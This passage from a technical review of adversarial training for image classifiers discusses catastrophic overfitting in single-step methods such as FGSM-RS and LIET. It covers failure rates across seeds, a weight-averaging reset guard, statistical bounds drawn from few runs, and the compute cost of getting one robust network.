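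Scores can vary little between runs even when training is unstable, as with plain FGSM. If every run collapses and the program saves a similar early checkpoint each time, the scores will be close.

Teymourian and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM-RS, using three seeds for each. They report scores at or near zero for collapsed runs, which makes failures easier to count. The last column of the table gives the number of failures that would produce their reported means and standard deviations.

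| Network | FGSM-RS, AutoAttack | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 0 of 3 |
| SENet-18 | 27.49 ± 19.44% | 1 of 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 2 of 3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 3 of 3 |

The first three networks are variants of one 18-layer design, and three runs each are too few to tell whether their failure rates differ. The FGSM-RS runs that did not collapse scored about 41–42%, while ten-step training reached about 46% on all three networks. FGSM-RS would therefore not match ten-step training on these networks even if it never collapsed.

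The failure rate also depends on the length of training. Li and colleagues ran FGSM-RS with 25 seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate on that schedule is at least 89%.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan attributes catastrophic overfitting to the weights drifting in directions that hardly affect the training loss. To test this, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their latest, collapsed values. Along the way, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so the loss gradient does little to push the weights back.

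After each epoch, the guard measures the PGD-10 accuracy of the latest weights on the validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best value so far in the run, the guard resets the weights to their running average and training continues. It waits at least three epochs between resets and makes no more than five in a run.

Pan chose 8 points because it lies in a gap between normal and abnormal drops. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, validation accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6 points. Setting the threshold too low does little harm. At 3 points, the guard fired needlessly in all three test runs, but they still scored 49.9–50.5%.

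Setting the threshold too high can ruin a run. Pan repeated one run with thresholds of 8 and 10 points, and the two versions were identical through epoch 18. The guard fired at the first abnormal epoch with the 8-point threshold, and the run finished at 50.61%. It fired one epoch later with the 10-point threshold, and that run finished at 7.94%.

The running average helps explain why one epoch matters so much. With a decay rate of 0.9995 and 383 batches per epoch, the latest epoch makes up about 17% of the average and the latest two about 32%. The later the guard triggers, the more of the average comes from collapsed weights.

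A reset at a fixed epoch, with no check, rescued the same run almost as well (49.99%), so the repair comes from the average, and the check only determines when to reset. The guard doesn't work for every method. On plain FGSM training it reached just 38.34%, because the average drifts along with the weights. It also cannot detect a collapse that leaves validation accuracy high, as happened in one of Pan's unguarded runs.

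### How little four clean runs prove

With the guard, all four CIFAR-10 runs finished without a collapse. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of four clean runs is (1 − p)⁴. The highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^4 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

Pan reports this bound of 53% as a limitation. It falls slowly as the number of clean runs grows:

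| Clean runs, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Most results in this field come from three to five seeds, so they cannot rule out frequent failures. The same is true of the benchmark's three runs of weight-averaged PGD training, but plain PGD training has been tested in many more runs elsewhere. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 16 budgets with five seeds each and saw no collapse. If the risk were the same at every budget, those 80 runs would put the failure rate below 4%.

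The four guarded runs are also weaker evidence for the guard than they seem. The guard fired in only one of them, three or four times (Pan gives both figures). Seed 1 had collapsed without the guard, but its guarded run finished without a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse. If half of all runs fail without a guard, four in a row would survive by luck about 6% of the time. The comparison of thresholds on a single run is better evidence that the guard works, because only the timing of the reset differed.

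### Measured time and memory

Methods that prevent collapse usually need more time or memory than plain single-step training. Pan and Yao measured both for whole training runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, time | Tiny-ImageNet, time | Tiny-ImageNet, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 8,163 s | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 11,463 s | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 s | 11,200 s | 18.57 GB |
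| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 35,944 s | 6.76 GB |
| PGD | 6,954 s | 28,575 s | 4.47 GB |
| PGD, weight-averaged | 7,027 s | 28,573 s | 4.56 GB |

LIET is 2.7 times as fast as weight-averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 times as fast on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign, which protects against collapse, takes a fifth less time than multi-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but 26% more on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is only moderately robust.

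FGSM-PGI trains about as fast as LIET but needs four times as much memory on Tiny-ImageNet because it saves gradients. Saving one number per pixel value takes about 0.6 GB for all of CIFAR-10 and 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet, and would take about 70 GB for ImageNet-100 at full resolution. Teymourian and colleagues could not train ATAS, a single-step method whose memory use also grows with the dataset, on Tiny-ImageNet because their graphics card had too little memory.

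Pan's guarded method takes 1.05 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with about two hours for PGD training. The method's penalties need the network's output on the original image, which adds a forward pass to every batch. The guard adds no time under the benchmark's protocol, which already runs the validation check, but anyone training outside the benchmark would have to add that check. It runs PGD-10 on 1,000 images, which takes about 10,000 forward-backward pairs. An epoch of FGSM training takes about 98,000, so checking once per epoch adds roughly 10% to FGSM training and about 2% to ten-step training.

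### The expected cost of one good network

Suppose a training run costs c and fails with probability q, independently of other runs. On average it takes 1/(1 − q) runs to get one that succeeds, so a good network costs

$$\frac{c}{1-q}$$

If a check stops each failing run after a fraction f of its length, the cost falls to

$$c\left(1 + \frac{f\,q}{1-q}\right)$$

The table applies both formulas to LIET's running time on CIFAR-10. LIET's three benchmark runs show no sign of failure, so the failure rates are hypothetical. In the last column, a check stops failing runs a fifth of the way through, roughly when plain FGSM collapsed in Pan's experiments.

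| Failure rate | Failures found at the end | Failures stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,605 s | 2,605 s |
| 25% | 3,473 s | 2,779 s |
| 50% | 5,210 s | 3,126 s |
| 63% | 7,041 s | 3,492 s |
| 80% | 13,025 s | 4,689 s |
| 90% | 26,050 s | 7,294 s |

Weight-averaged PGD training takes 7,027 seconds, so without early stopping, single-step training no longer saves time once about 63% of its runs fail. That is also the highest failure rate consistent with three runs that all succeeded.

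Pan's unguarded method can tolerate fewer failures before it loses its time advantage over PGD training, because each run takes more than half as long as PGD training. At a failure rate of 50%, getting a good network would take 2.1 hours on average if failures were detected only at the end of a run, which is slightly longer than PGD training. Stopping failed runs a fifth of the way through would reduce this to about 1.3 hours. The true failure rate is very uncertain, since two failures in four runs are compatible with any rate from 7% to 93%.

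An average also understates the risk for someone with a deadline. At a failure rate of 50%, three runs in a row all fail one time in eight, and it takes five runs to raise the chance of at least one success above 95%.

### When monitoring and repeating is enough

Supporters of single-step training reply that a collapse is easy to spot and a short run is easy to repeat. Wong and colleagues run PGD on one training batch to detect a collapse, which drops accuracy on that batch to zero, and then stop training. Li and colleagues instead switch to PGD training until the network recovers. Their runs took 28 minutes, compared with 166 for full PGD training, but produced less robust networks.

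Monitoring may not need a separate attack. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine between the gradient used to compute the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. The weight update already produces the second gradient, as in SORA, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged, a warning that a once-per-epoch check would have missed.

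The reply is convincing for small networks, where a run takes under an hour, the quick validation check detects collapse, and a fair share of runs avoid it. Repeating runs does not help on the long schedule of Li and colleagues, where all 25 FGSM-RS runs failed. If a collapsed network can pass the validation check, every candidate also needs a full AutoAttack evaluation, which adds compute to each attempt.

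Repeating a run with a new seed also helps only if the settings are right. Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights for GradAlign on PathMNIST, a dataset of small images of colorectal tissue, at a budget of 8/255. None gave more than 9% accuracy under PGD-10. N-FGSM did best there with half its usual step size, reaching 37.08%, but that setting lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. They argue that a method that needs several runs to find workable settings is no longer fast. By the CIFAR-10 figures above, three LIET runs already take more compute than one run of weight-averaged PGD training.

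Multi-step training can need tuning too. TRADES predicted the same class for every PathMNIST image in all three runs on two of the four convolutional networks tested. Ordinary ten-step PGD training was stable on all four and reached 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack on PreActResNet-18.

SORA scored 35.54% on the same network with the settings it uses on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues chose two of those settings through a search on PathMNIST itself, in which SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%.
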